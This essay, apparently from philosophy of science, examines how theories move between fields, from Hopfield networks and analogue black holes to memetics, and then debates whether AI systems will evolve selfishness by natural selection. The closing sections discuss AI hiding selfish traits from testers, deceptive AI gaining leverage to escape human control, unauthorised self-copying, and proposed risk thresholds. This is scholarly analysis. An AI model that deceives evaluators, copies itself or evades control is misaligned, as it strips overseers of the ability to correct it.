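Hopfield stored memories using a rule based on an idea of the psychologist Donald Hebb. The weight between two neurons goes up by one for every memory in which their states match, and down by one for every memory in which they differ. To recall a memory, the network updates one neuron at a time, in random order. A neuron switches on if its total input, Σ T_ij V_j, is above zero and off if it is below.

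Hopfield still had to show that this procedure runs downhill, because nothing in the switching rule mentions E. He defined E as the magnet's formula with V in place of S and T in place of J. When neuron i changes by ΔV_i, the general result is

ΔE = −½ ΔV_i Σ (T_ij + T_ji) V_j

The switching rule depends on T_ij, the weight of the connection into neuron i. The change in E depends also on T_ji, the weight of the connection going the other way. If the two weights are equal, the formula reduces to

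ΔE = −ΔV_i Σ T_ij V_j

A neuron switches on (ΔV_i = +1) only when the sum is positive, and off (ΔV_i = −1) only when it is negative. E therefore falls with every switch. The network has a finite number of states, so it must eventually stop in a valley.

The proof therefore depends on symmetric connections. Magnets have this symmetry automatically, because the interaction energy belongs to the pair of spins. But Hopfield pointed out that a real neuron may send a connection to another and get none back, so the assumption that justified applying the energy function to neurons is false of brains.

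He used computer simulations to test how much this mattered. In some, he gave networks of 30 neurons random, unequal weights. Fifty runs with one such set of weights all ended in one of two or three final conditions. Most often these were stable states, but occasionally a network cycled between two states or wandered within a small group of similar ones. In other simulations, he stored memories but allowed connections in only one direction between any two neurons. These networks made more errors but still had stable minima.

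Hopfield also had to test whether his network's stable states were the memories stored in it, a question that a physicist studying a spin glass doesn't need to ask. With 100 neurons and five memories, recall was nearly always perfect. With 15 memories, about half came back with fewer than five wrong neurons and the rest turned into something quite different. He put the limit at roughly 0.15 memories per neuron. When he started 30-neuron networks in random states, with five memories stored, about 85 per cent of the runs ended in a stored memory and 10 per cent in stable states of no obvious meaning.

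All this is good evidence about a class of networks. Hopfield noted that engineers could build such a network in silicon, and they can make its connections symmetric so that the theorem applies. The evidence about brains is much weaker, because the simulations contained no real neurons. Hopfield argued that the results barely depended on the details of the model and so would probably hold if more biology were added. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) reviews later uses of the model for cell differentiation and molecular self-assembly. Each of these uses needs its own account of what the units and weights are.

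Knuuttila and Loettgers use the case to object to Humphreys. They doubt that anybody could have checked Hopfield's assumptions, because physics concepts such as temperature and phase transitions match no empirical property of neural networks. The objection is only partly right, because the proof that E falls doesn't use temperature. It uses symmetric connections and switching one neuron at a time, and people can check both. But Knuuttila and Loettgers are right that Hopfield used the model without waiting for its assumptions to be true of brains, and waiting would have held back neuroscience.

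### A fluid in place of a black hole

In Hopfield's case, researchers could at least examine neurons, but physicists have also used shared equations to draw conclusions about something they can't examine.

Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off a faint glow of heat. Nobody has seen it, because the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, would drown it out. The calculation is also open to doubt, because the escaping waves become so short when traced back towards the edge of the black hole that physicists no longer trust the theory Hawking used.

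William Unruh proposed a substitute in 1981. If water drains from a bath faster than sound travels through water, sound from below a certain point can never get out. Physicists call this a "dumb hole", meaning mute. Sound waves near that point obey an equation of the same form as Hawking's for waves near a black hole, and his reasoning implies that a faint glow of sound should appear there. The derivation for sound also has a similar weak point, because it treats the fluid as continuous even though the sound waves, traced back, become shorter than the gaps between atoms. If the glow appears anyway, the fluid's fine structure doesn't prevent it. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported the effect in a Bose–Einstein condensate, a cloud of atoms so cold that they act as a single quantum system. He inferred it from correlations between pairs of sound particles on opposite sides of the horizon.

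Physicists disagree about what such experiments prove. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) quotes Steinhauer describing them as "experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction" and Daniel Harlow saying they "won't teach us anything about black holes".

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg, in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, defend the more hopeful view. In their scheme, an experimenter who sees the effect in the fluid may infer it in the black hole if one model describes the fluid well enough, another describes the black hole well enough, and the two models have the same mathematical form. They admit that identical form is not enough, since the systems differ at small scales, so they also appeal to universality, the fact that systems with different small-scale physics can show the same large-scale behaviour. Calculations by Unruh and Ralf Schützhold in 2005 indicate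 that, under certain conditions, the glow appears whatever the small-scale physics is. Observing it in several different materials would further support this.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that the scheme assumes what it sets out to prove. Hawking radiation follows from the black-hole model, so anyone who accepts that the model describes real black holes has already accepted that they radiate. In their view, the experiments can confirm that anything the model accurately describes will radiate, but not that it accurately describes real black holes. Appealing to universality doesn't help, because someone must still show that black holes meet its conditions, and one of those conditions conflicts with a basic symmetry of relativity that experiments have so far upheld.

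Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, also stress that the universality result is conditional. Unruh and Schützhold described exceptions that did not look unphysical, and called it an open question whether their conditions hold for black holes. A later Bayesian version of the argument that the experiments support claims about black holes assigns a prior probability above one half to the claim that small-scale physics makes no difference. Nappo and Cangiotti think nobody is entitled to a prior that high, and with a lower one the experiments add much less support. They still reject the view that the experiments confirm nothing, and compare them to drug tests on mice, which give limited but real support to conclusions about people.

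This middle position seems the most reasonable. The experiments weaken the suspicion that Hawking's result came only from ignoring fine structure. They do little to settle whether the model fits black holes at all, because no number of successful experiments on fluids can establish the fact about black holes that Norton would want as a warrant.

### Does the term keep its meaning?

The cases of the fish, the magnets and the black hole suggest four questions to ask about any borrowed model or theorem. The first is whether its terms still mean what they did in the original field. If, as Humphreys says, a template's empirical content comes entirely from the statement of what its symbols stand for, then changing that statement replaces all of the content. Hopfield's "energy," for example, is not the energy that a brain gets from food, so his proof does not show that remembering saves calories.

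Philosophers who side with Houkes and Zwart would say that this goes too far, because a thin meaning survives. In Hopfield's network, E is still a quantity that falls until the system settles. A change of meaning does no harm as long as the conclusion uses only the part that survived. It becomes a problem when a writer proves something using a word in one sense and then draws a conclusion that needs the other.

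### Do the theorem's assumptions hold in the target?

Humphreys holds that the empirical case for moving a template to a new field ultimately depends on whether its assumptions are true there. Harris tried to meet this demand by reworking Fisher's theorem for self-designing AI. The question also arises for singular learning theory, a body of mathematics about Bayesian learning that some researchers apply to networks trained by gradient descent.

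Assumptions in science are seldom exactly true, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters. Herfeld reports Seamus Bradley and Karim Thébault's view that when a model is given a radically new interpretation, its idealisations must be justified again. An approximation that was harmless for gases may cause serious errors when applied to people. A false assumption doesn't show that the conclusion is false, but the borrower can no longer rely on the proof and needs other evidence. Hopfield's proof that his networks settle down assumed symmetric connections, and he used simulations to show that they mostly settled down without symmetry.

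### Can its quantities be defined and measured there?

Artem Kaznatcheev and Chia-Hua Lin separate two steps that are easy to confuse. The first links the mathematics to concepts in the new field, and the second links those concepts to things that somebody can measure. They studied how game theory moved from mathematical work on cancer into laboratory experiments on cancer cells, where the theory had no empirical content until the second step was taken. A writer who says that an AI system has "fitness" or "entropy" has taken only the first step. To take the second, the writer must also say what to count, and over which set of systems or states.

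Knuuttila and Loettgers would object to making this a strict requirement, because Hopfield's model was fruitful even though some of its borrowed concepts had no measurable counterpart in the brain. Humphreys himself accepts that some parts of a model may be mere instruments. A reasonable compromise is to require measurement only for the quantities the conclusion is about, so that if someone predicts a quantity will rise, there is a way to tell whether it did.

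### Does it predict something that rival accounts do not?

Several processes can produce a power law, so finding a power law is not evidence for any one of them over the others. Humphreys says that two representations differ in empirical content if one makes a prediction that the other doesn't. A borrowed theory that makes no distinctive prediction may still be true, but its success is no reason to prefer it to its rivals. Frank's formula, which fits both natural selection and gradient descent, makes no distinctive prediction about whether a trained AI will be safe.

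Some philosophers would call the demand for distinctive predictions too narrow. Marcel Boumans and Herfeld judge a transferred model partly by whether it helps people define and refine new problems, and a model can do that for years before it makes a distinctive prediction. This makes the model worth pursuing but does not show that it is true.

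## What went wrong, and right, when other fields borrowed from physics and biology?

Many borrowers have skipped these four questions about meaning, assumptions, measurement and rival predictions. The inventor of one widely borrowed theory was among the first to object.

### Shannon and the bandwagon

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, published a theory of how much information a communication line can carry. He measured information by uncertainty, so a source produces more information when its next symbol is harder to predict. The measure has the same mathematical form as entropy in physics. He disregarded what the messages meant. Within a few years biologists, psychologists, linguists and economists were using the theory.

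In a short editorial, *The Bandwagon*, Shannon (1956) told researchers in other fields who were borrowing information theory that its core was a branch of mathematics with results "aimed in a very specific direction". He thought some early applications were promising and expected many of the theory's concepts to prove useful elsewhere. But applying them was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain" and required hypotheses and experiments. For example, he wrote, if people sometimes act like an ideal decoder, that is an experimental fact, and researchers must test it under many conditions.

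The most common mistake was to treat Shannon's information theory as a theory of meaning. Kline (2004), in *What Is Information Theory a Theory Of?*, traces this partly to Warren Weaver, who popularised the theory. Weaver distinguished sending symbols accurately from conveying meaning and affecting conduct, but then suggested that a theory of the first was largely a theory of the other two. In the 1970s the information scientist Jack Belzer had seventy people predict the relevance of documents from abstracts or single paragraphs. He put the resulting probabilities into entropy equations and claimed to have measured the "amount of meaningful information" in the documents. As Kline points out, Shannon's quantity describes a set of possible messages, not the content of any one of them.

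In 1958, Peter Elias of MIT mocked the fashion for applying information theory to other fields with an imaginary paper called "Information Theory, Photosynthesis and Religion". James Perry, who worked on computerised literature searches, had already defended borrowers, saying that a "borrower takes nothing away from the lender". His point is true, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a borrowed idea works.

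Calvin Mooers made good use of information theory when he designed a machine that found documents by sorting notched cards. He used a counterpart of Shannon's equation to calculate how much code each card should hold and how often the machine would pick a wrong one. He knew that searchers care about meaning, but he didn't use the equation to measure it. His system sold, but according to Kline, most other applications of the theory in information science between 1948 and 1970 seem to have produced nothing lasting, though a method from the 1970s later became the basis of some data compression on personal computers.

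Psychologists borrowed Shannon's information theory, and in early experiments people's reaction times rose in step with his measure of uncertainty, but exceptions soon appeared. The theory treats the possible signals as interchangeable labels, whereas a listener's judgement of a musical tone depends on how close it was to the tone before.

Information theory has since returned to the study of the mind. Langlois, Imel and colleagues (2025), in *Information Theory and Cognitive Science*, list successful applications to memory, perception, decision-making and language, and present them as evidence against Shannon's reservations. Sims, in *Information is not enough*, credits part of the recovery to rate-distortion theory, which considers how serious different errors are as well as how much information is transmitted. Confusing two similar tones can then count as a smaller mistake than confusing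 two very different ones. This removes the assumption that caused the trouble, that all errors are equally serious. These successes don't refute Shannon, who had asked for this kind of slow work.

### Utility as energy

In *More Heat than Light* (1989), the economist Philip Mirowski accused his profession of "brazen daylight robbery". He argued that the founders of neoclassical economics, the dominant school since the 1870s, took the energy physics of their day and replaced "energy" with "utility", the satisfaction a person gets from goods.

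The main evidence is an equation. In physics, certain forces are the slopes of a potential energy. In the economic version, the price p_i that a consumer will pay for a little more of good i is the slope of utility U as the quantity x_i increases:

p_i = ∂U/∂x_i

Mirowski objected that potential energy has other properties that utility lacks. Potential energy depends only on where an object is, not on how it got there, so utility would have to be the same whether a diner eats the soup or the pudding first. Physical motion of this kind is reversible, so consuming something could never change a person's tastes. Potential and kinetic energy also add up to a constant, so utility and money would have to as well, although they have different units.

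Hands (1992), in *More Light and Less Heat*, accepts most of this history and adds a technical point. For prices to be the slopes of a utility function, they must satisfy

∂p_i/∂x_j = ∂p_j/∂x_i

so that an extra unit of bread changes the price of cheese exactly as much as an extra unit of cheese changes the price of bread. For consumers who maximise utility, this would mean that all goods respond to income in the same proportion. Someone who became 10 per cent richer would buy 10 per cent more of everything, including salt. That is false, and the standard theory assumes only a weaker symmetry: the value of ∂x_i/∂p_j + x_j ∂x_i/∂M, where M is income, must stay the same when i and j change places.

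The weaker condition is enough for a theory of individual choice, but economists also wanted results about whole markets that needed the stronger one. In the 1940s Paul Samuelson hoped to show that if prices settle down after a disturbance, economists can predict whether a given change will raise or lower them. This is true in special cases but not in general. It would be true with the stronger symmetry, because prices would then move along the slope of a single function, as Hopfield's network does when its connections are symmetric.

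Hands still thinks Mirowski overstates the damage. Other ideas, including Adam Smith's invisible hand, also shaped economics, as did evidence. No economist writes a model in which prices fall when demand exceeds supply, because markets seldom behave that way. Donald McCloskey complained that the critics had mistaken Samuelson's mathematics for the core of economics. For McCloskey, the core is the idea that self-interest, limited by competition, explains such facts as the rise in real wages since 1840. In *Non-natural Social Science* (1993), a volume of responses, Jack Birner replied that a hidden agenda lay behind Mirowski's own philosophy of mathematics.

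The missing conservation law is a strong objection to the view that utility really is a kind of energy. It is a much weaker objection to modern consumer theory, which mostly uses utility just to rank options. Any function that gives the same ranking works equally well, so there is no fixed quantity to conserve. The theory only has to assume that people choose the option they rank highest among those they can afford.

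### Metaphor and proof

Economists at least wrote down equations that others could check. *Fashionable Nonsense* (1998), by the physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont, collects passages in which well-known French intellectuals used mathematics and physics without providing equations that could be checked. Sokal and Bricmont complained, among other things, that these writers imported scientific concepts into the humanities with no conceptual or empirical justification. In 1996, Sokal had published a deliberately nonsensical article about quantum gravity in a cultural studies journal.

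One of Sokal and Bricmont's examples is the writer Régis Debray's use of Gödel's theorem. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, covers enough arithmetic and can be listed by a mechanical procedure, then some arithmetical statement can be neither proved nor disproved from it. Debray inferred that no society can be complete in itself either, so every society needs a founder or something sacred outside it. He also used the theorem to explain why the Soviets had to embalm Lenin. But a society has no axioms or rules of proof, so "incomplete" doesn't mean the same thing in Debray's conclusion as it does in the theorem. The philosopher Jacques Bouveresse, who sided with Sokal and Bricmont, devoted much of *Prodiges et vertiges de l'analogie* (1999) to this example.

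Defenders of such writing say that it is metaphor and that nobody should read it as proof. Sokal and Bricmont answer that a metaphor normally uses something familiar to explain something unfamiliar, and few readers know Gödel's theorem better than they know politics. Bouveresse complains that writers present a claim as a consequence of the theorem, then call it a metaphor when a mathematician objects.

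The appeal to metaphor succeeds as a defence, but it gives up the support that Gödel seemed to provide. Debray may still be right that political communities need a revered founder, but the evidence would have to come from history and anthropology.

### Sudden jumps

In 1972 the French mathematician René Thom published a theory of how gradual causes produce sudden effects. He considered systems that settle at the bottom of a valley in a smooth landscape, while a few slowly changing quantities alter the landscape's shape. The best-known case, the cusp, has the formula

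V(x) = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax

where x is the state of the system and a and b are the slowly changing quantities. The system can rest where the slope is zero, that is, where x³ − bx − a = 0. If 4b³ is greater than 27a², there are two valleys with a ridge between them. As a changes, one valley becomes shallower and finally disappears, and the system jumps to the other. Thom showed that with up to four such quantities there are, in typical cases, only seven basic patterns of this kind. The subject became known as catastrophe theory.

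Christopher Zeeman, a British mathematician, applied catastrophe theory to animals and people. In his most famous example, a dog's behaviour ranges from flight to attack, depending on its fear and rage. A dog that is both very frightened and very angry may cower until a small provocation makes it attack. Zeeman also modelled stock-market crashes and prison riots.

Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann's *Claims and Accomplishments of Applied Catastrophe Theory*, published in *Nature* in 1977, criticised the theory's applications in biology and social science for faulty reasoning, far-fetched assumptions and exaggerated claims. The mathematics supports much of their case. Thom's classification describes a landscape only near the point where its valleys merge, and it still holds when you smoothly stretch or bend the axes. It therefore can't predict how much provocation will make a dog attack.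 Applying it also assumes that the dog's behaviour settles into the valleys of some landscape, which nobody had shown, and there was no agreed scale for measuring rage.

Supporters replied that the theory had worked well in physics. It describes the bright curves of light at the bottom of a swimming pool and how a loaded beam buckles. In both cases physicists already know the function that serves as the landscape. The economist J. Barkley Rosser argued in 2007 that his colleagues had been too quick to abandon the theory, since markets do sometimes jump. Statisticians have also developed versions of the cusp that allow for random variation, so researchers can fit them to data and compare them with other models. These replies don't validate the original model of the dog, which researchers would still have to test on dogs.

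### Are most networks scale-free?

In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported that three very different networks followed a power law, in which the share of nodes with k links is proportional to k^−α. They attributed this to a growth process in which new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones, which Redner later tested on citations. They borrowed the idea of universality from the physics of complex systems and argued that many kinds of networks share the pattern.

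Holme (2019) explains in *Rare and everywhere* that if a "scale-free" network has twice as many nodes with two thousand links as with three thousand, it also has twice as many with two hundred as with three hundred. Newman (2003) warned in *The structure and function of complex networks* that only the distribution of links is scale-free, and that other properties of the same network usually do have a scale.

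According to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), random networks that follow a power law survive accidental failures well but are vulnerable to deliberate attacks and to the spread of disease. Yet for years researchers mostly identified power laws by plotting the data on logarithmic axes and looking for a straight line.

Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, ran a much harder test on 928 sets of network data from biology, technology, transport, information and social life. They converted each data set into one or more simple networks. For each network, they fitted a power law to only the nodes with the most links, tested whether the fit was plausible, and compared it with four other distributions on the same nodes. Several of these choices favoured the power law, since the procedure selected the part of the data that a power law fitted best.

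| Category | Main requirement | Share of data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | No other distribution fits better | 46% |
| Weakest | The power law is statistically plausible | 29% |
| Weak | It is plausible and covers at least 50 nodes | 19% |
| Strong | It also meets the Super-Weak requirement, with α between 2 and 3 | 10% |
| Strongest | Nearly all the simple networks from the data set qualify | 4% |
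| Not scale-free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 49% |

The categories overlap, so the figures add up to more than 100 per cent. The comparison with the log-normal, another distribution with a few very large values, was especially damaging to the case for the power law. The log-normal fitted better in 48 per cent of the data sets and the power law in 12 per cent, while neither was clearly better in the rest.

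Critics replied that "scale-free" describes what a network approaches as it grows without limit, so a finite network could fail a statistical test now and pass it after growing. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) made the most careful version of this argument in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, which responded to an early draft of Broido and Clauset's paper. They argued that real data are too messy for a pure power law, just as friction hides Newton's laws on Earth. Their definition allows a distribution to have any shape up to some large number of links, provided it approaches a power law beyond that. By this standard, 49 per cent of the undirected networks they examined, from a collection of 115 networks of all kinds, were power-law networks.

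Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical test can determine whether a finite network meets the looser definition, because the power law might begin just beyond the largest node. Their own classification used three methods of estimating the exponent and a cut-off that they call completely arbitrary.

Even the choice of method can change the answer. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, refitted 3,440 lists of link counts from the data that Broido and Clauset had used. Many nodes have the same number of links, so the cutoff where the fit begins can fall within a group of tied nodes. In 9.9 per cent of the lists, the number of tied nodes included determined whether the estimate implied a finite or an infinite variance, and some of the theory's most striking predictions depend on which it is. In simulations for *Scale-freeness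 under node removal* (2026), two tests of scale-freeness gave conflicting results for some networks that had grown by preferential attachment and then lost a fifth of their nodes.

The claim that most real networks closely follow a power law did badly when tested. The claim about endless growth could still be true, but supporting it requires evidence of how each network grows, which Holme notes is hard to get and often doesn't exist. The growth model also implies that the oldest websites have the most links, but often they don't. Its defenders reply that it was meant to explain only one feature and must be extended to fit particular cases. For many purposes the dispute may not matter, because it is enough to know that a few nodes have far more links than most.

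### Memes and cultural evolution

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that natural selection acts on anything that makes copies of itself. He proposed "memes" as the cultural counterpart of genes. These are things such as tunes, catchphrases, fashions and ways of making pots, which pass from brain to brain by imitation. A meme that lasted a long time, spread quickly and was copied accurately would succeed, even if it did its carriers no good. Susan Blackmore built a general theory of human culture on this idea in *The Meme Machine* (1999).

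The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected in 2000 that most cultural items are not copied. He argued that something is a copy only if the original causes it, the two are alike in the relevant ways, and the likeness comes from information in the original. Contagious laughter fails the last condition because the person who catches it already knew how to laugh.

Dawkins replied that when a lesson in folding a paper boat passes down a line of twenty children, the last boat may be as good as the first, because each child grasps the instruction "fold the corners to the middle" and ignores the teacher's shaky folds. Sperber answered that this example supports his own case, because each child has to work out what the teacher intended and so supplies part of the information. The idea of a meme also had a practical weakness, since nobody could agree where one meme ended and the next began. The *Journal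 of Memetics* ran from 1997 to 2005, and in its last issue Bruce Edmonds wrote that the analogy with genes had failed to produce substantive results.

A different group of researchers had borrowed the equations of population genetics and changed them. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, and later Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, let people learn from friends and teachers as well as parents, alter what they learned, and choose whom to imitate. In one of Boyd and Richerson's models, each learner observes three people and leans towards the majority. If a share p of the population has some habit, the share in the next generation is

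p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where D is the strength of the leaning. When D is zero, people copy at random and on average nothing changes. When D is positive, any habit that more than half the population has will spread. Ordinary genetic inheritance has no such rule, since a child doesn't inherit whichever gene is commonest among the neighbours.

These models don't require a unit that is copied exactly. In 2002 Joseph Henrich and Boyd showed that a population can preserve a useful practice even when every learner copies it badly, because following the majority cancels out many individual mistakes. Sperber and his followers still think that how learners reconstruct ideas matters more than whom they imitate, but the disagreement is now about the relative size of two effects, which experiments can address.

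A population model can also fit the data without being the right explanation. In 2003 Matthew Hahn and Alexander Bentley found that a model in which parents copy names at random, and occasionally invent one, reproduces the distribution of popularity among American baby names. That distribution follows a power law, however, and other ways of choosing names can produce one too.

### Where the failures came from

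Belzer's measure of meaningful information and Debray's argument about incomplete societies failed because a word changed meaning between the borrowed theory and the conclusion, so more data would not have helped. Once a critic restored the word's original meaning, the theory had no bearing on the claim.

False assumptions did less lasting harm. Psychologists had treated signals as interchangeable, economists had assumed a symmetry that consumers lack, and memeticists had assumed faithful copying. In each field, researchers could identify the false assumption, replace it, and check which results still held. They usually had to accept a weaker conclusion. Economists lost Samuelson's general rule about markets but kept a theory of choice, and students of culture continued to use the idea of selection without the idea of a cultural gene.

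The main problem with both Zeeman's model of dog aggression and the early claims about networks was a lack of good tests. Nobody could check the dog model's assumptions because there was no scale for rage. Network researchers had data, but for years they relied on a method that could not distinguish a power law from the alternatives. Claims made without good tests can also turn into disputes about definitions, as happened when better tests arrived and part of the argument moved to what "scale-free" means.

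These cases can't show how often borrowing fails, because critics write about notorious examples. The borrowed mathematics was sound in all of them, including the theorems of Shannon, Gödel and Thom, so a theorem's prestige in its own field is very weak evidence for an argument that uses it elsewhere.

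## Will AI systems evolve by natural selection?

Memetics struggled partly because people seldom copy ideas exactly, but natural selection does not require exact copies. Lewontin's 1970 definition requires only that individuals vary, that some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others, and that offspring tend to inherit this advantage. Hendrycks gives reasons to expect all three in AI. Agents will vary because companies will adapt them to different jobs. Users will adopt some agents far more widely than others. Developers make new systems by copying, adjusting or imitating old ones, and they reuse earlier designs and data even when they train a system from scratch.

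Hendrycks says that car designs, legal systems and musical genres also meet the conditions for natural selection. He explains that these are harmless because a car design is not an agent, and many other evolving things can't exist without people. Much of the danger in his argument therefore comes from AI systems' ability to act on their own, and selection matters because it would influence how they act.

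Biologists disagree about whether the theory of natural selection covers today's language models, which developers update and retrain. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey describes such systems as persisting without descent and changing in a non-Darwinian way. By contrast, *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members never reproduce. This dispute about definitions won't settle how AI will behave, because that depends on which traits selection favours.

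### From selection to selfishness

Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He bases the first claim on competition. Companies and governments that hand decisions to AI will beat rivals that don't, and supervisors who find no mistakes for months will stop checking. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the options of the first and a few more, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy it. An agent built into a company's daily work is also harder to switch off than an easily replaced one, so it will last longer whether or not it wants to survive.

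Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms that lead animals to cooperate would also protect people. Animals may help others that can return the favour, but an AI far more capable than any human would gain little from human favours. Animals also help relatives, which share many of their genes, but AI systems would have much more in common with one another than with people. Cooperative groups can beat uncooperative ones, but a group made up only of AIs might beat one that also included people.

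Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends to. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless counts as selfish. This trait is much milder than the word suggests, and a product could have it without endangering anyone's life. To argue that selection would lead to catastrophe, Hendrycks has to show that it would favour deceiving people and gathering power in particular.

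### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In his clearest cases, parents pass on traits with high fidelity, variants differ by small steps, and success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Marginal cases include empires, which compete and grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce, and most computer viruses, which reproduce without mutating.

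AI development is far from the clearest cases of natural selection. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, so lines of descent merge. They also replace whole designs at once. The most important difference for Boudry and Friederich is that people choose which systems to copy and can foresee some of the consequences.

Breeders have selected many dog breeds for meekness and obedience, and they often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. Dogs vary, inherit their temperaments and reproduce at different rates, so they meet all of Lewontin's conditions, yet the result is the opposite of selfishness. Breeders who wanted fighting dogs were able to produce them too. Boudry and Friederich add that one could describe a cocker spaniel's genes as cleverly manipulating humans with floppy ears, but that this kind of "selfishness" is no reason to fear spaniels.

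They accuse Hendrycks of a shift of meaning. His argument has this form:

1. AI systems will undergo natural selection.
2. Natural selection produces selfish creatures.
3. AI systems will therefore become selfish.

No single meaning of "natural selection" makes both premises plausible. Lewontin's conditions support the first premise if the term includes selection by people. The second premise is plausible for blind selection, in which nobody chooses, but dogs are a counterexample if selection by people counts.

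Hendrycks partly anticipated this objection. In an appendix to his 2023 paper, he argues that the people who select AI systems are not really free to choose, because competition forces them to pick whatever keeps them in business. He therefore thinks it is fair to call their choices natural selection. This is a good defense of the term, but it makes the argument depend on the factual question of whether competition rewards dangerous traits.

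The historical evidence is mixed. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and governments regulate them. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument about nuclear power. Hendrycks, by contrast, points to the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers have since moved to neural networks that perform better but are much harder to understand.

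Aviation is a good guide only where buyers can see the faults. Everyone hears about a plane crash, but people may prefer a chatbot that flatters them and never notice the harm. Boudry and Friederich agree that the opacity of neural networks is an important difference, but reply that breeders worked for centuries without understanding genes. They also mention that those breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. The example therefore shows that ignorance need not lead to selfishness, but it is less reassuring about safety in general.

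A more intelligent animal might deceive its breeder, and Hendrycks argues that an AI could similarly hide its selfish traits if it knows its developers are testing it. Boudry and Friederich object that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so deception can't explain how the selfishness arose. A Darwinian explanation would also need many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing the trend and selecting against it.

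Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it has escaped that control. Boudry and Friederich concede that they would expect selfish and power-seeking AI, much as Hendrycks does, if AI systems became feral and copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money. Even then, they doubt that this outcome is certain, since a very intelligent AI might plan its own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. They also set aside a separate argument, that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself and gain resources.

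### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, makes a similar distinction but reaches a more alarming conclusion. In it, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They consider the ecosystem scenarios much more dangerous.

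Müller and colleagues also think that AI could evolve faster than animals do. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they say AI systems could pass on acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics by taking up genes from unrelated bacteria. Müller and colleagues argue that an AI could similarly work out which abilities it lacked and find code that supplied them. They want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

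Boudry replied to Müller and colleagues in *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter to the same journal. In his Quillette essay, he agrees with them that people worry too much about the moment when AI reaches human-level intelligence, since evolving systems might be dangerous long before that. He also agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat. But he thinks they overstate how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime, because humans still decide which systems to build and release.

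In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues begin with the precautionary principle. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They repeat that breeding can go wrong even under human control, and argue that deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to escape that control. They also cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without instructions or authorisation. They think this copying could lead to the ecosystem scenario but is not yet a result of evolution.

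Precaution can justify acting before there is proof, but it doesn't make the harm more likely, so it doesn't answer Boudry's claim about timing. Under the Rio principle, measures must also be cost-effective, and whether a measure is worth its cost depends partly on how probable the harm is. Müller and colleagues go further than the principle requires, saying that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Under that rule, a single very pessimistic expert could determine policy. They add that Hendrycks, with his background in AI, shares their intuition that regulators must act at once. His agreement would be stronger evidence if they had not relied on his paper for part of their case.

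Neither side says how an observer could tell that a breeder scenario was turning into an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five things about a system:

- whether it can start new copies of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
- whether it can rewrite or modify them;
- whether some variants do better, for example by scoring well on tests, attracting users or avoiding detection;
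- whether it has access to the outside world, for instance through a web browser or rented computers.

The first four correspond roughly to Lewontin's conditions, with copying listed separately. Rana and Singh also want developers to record which version descends from which, and to forbid certain steps, such as an AI acquiring computing power on its own. The record-keeping would be easy to defend as a precaution because it takes little effort. It would also provide a way to measure how far a given system meets the definition, which the literal claim has lacked.

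### When does selection raise fitness?

Even if AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, selection will not necessarily make them better and better at spreading, because the result also depends on how offspring differ from their parents. George Price published an equation in the early 1970s that separates the effect of selection from the effect of these differences. Harris derives it before turning to AI.

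Suppose a population contains several types. Type n makes up a share xₙ of the population and has fitness fₙ, the rate at which its members reproduce. The average fitness is ⟨f⟩ = Σ xₙfₙ. In the next generation, the offspring of type n make up the share

sₙ = xₙfₙ / ⟨f⟩

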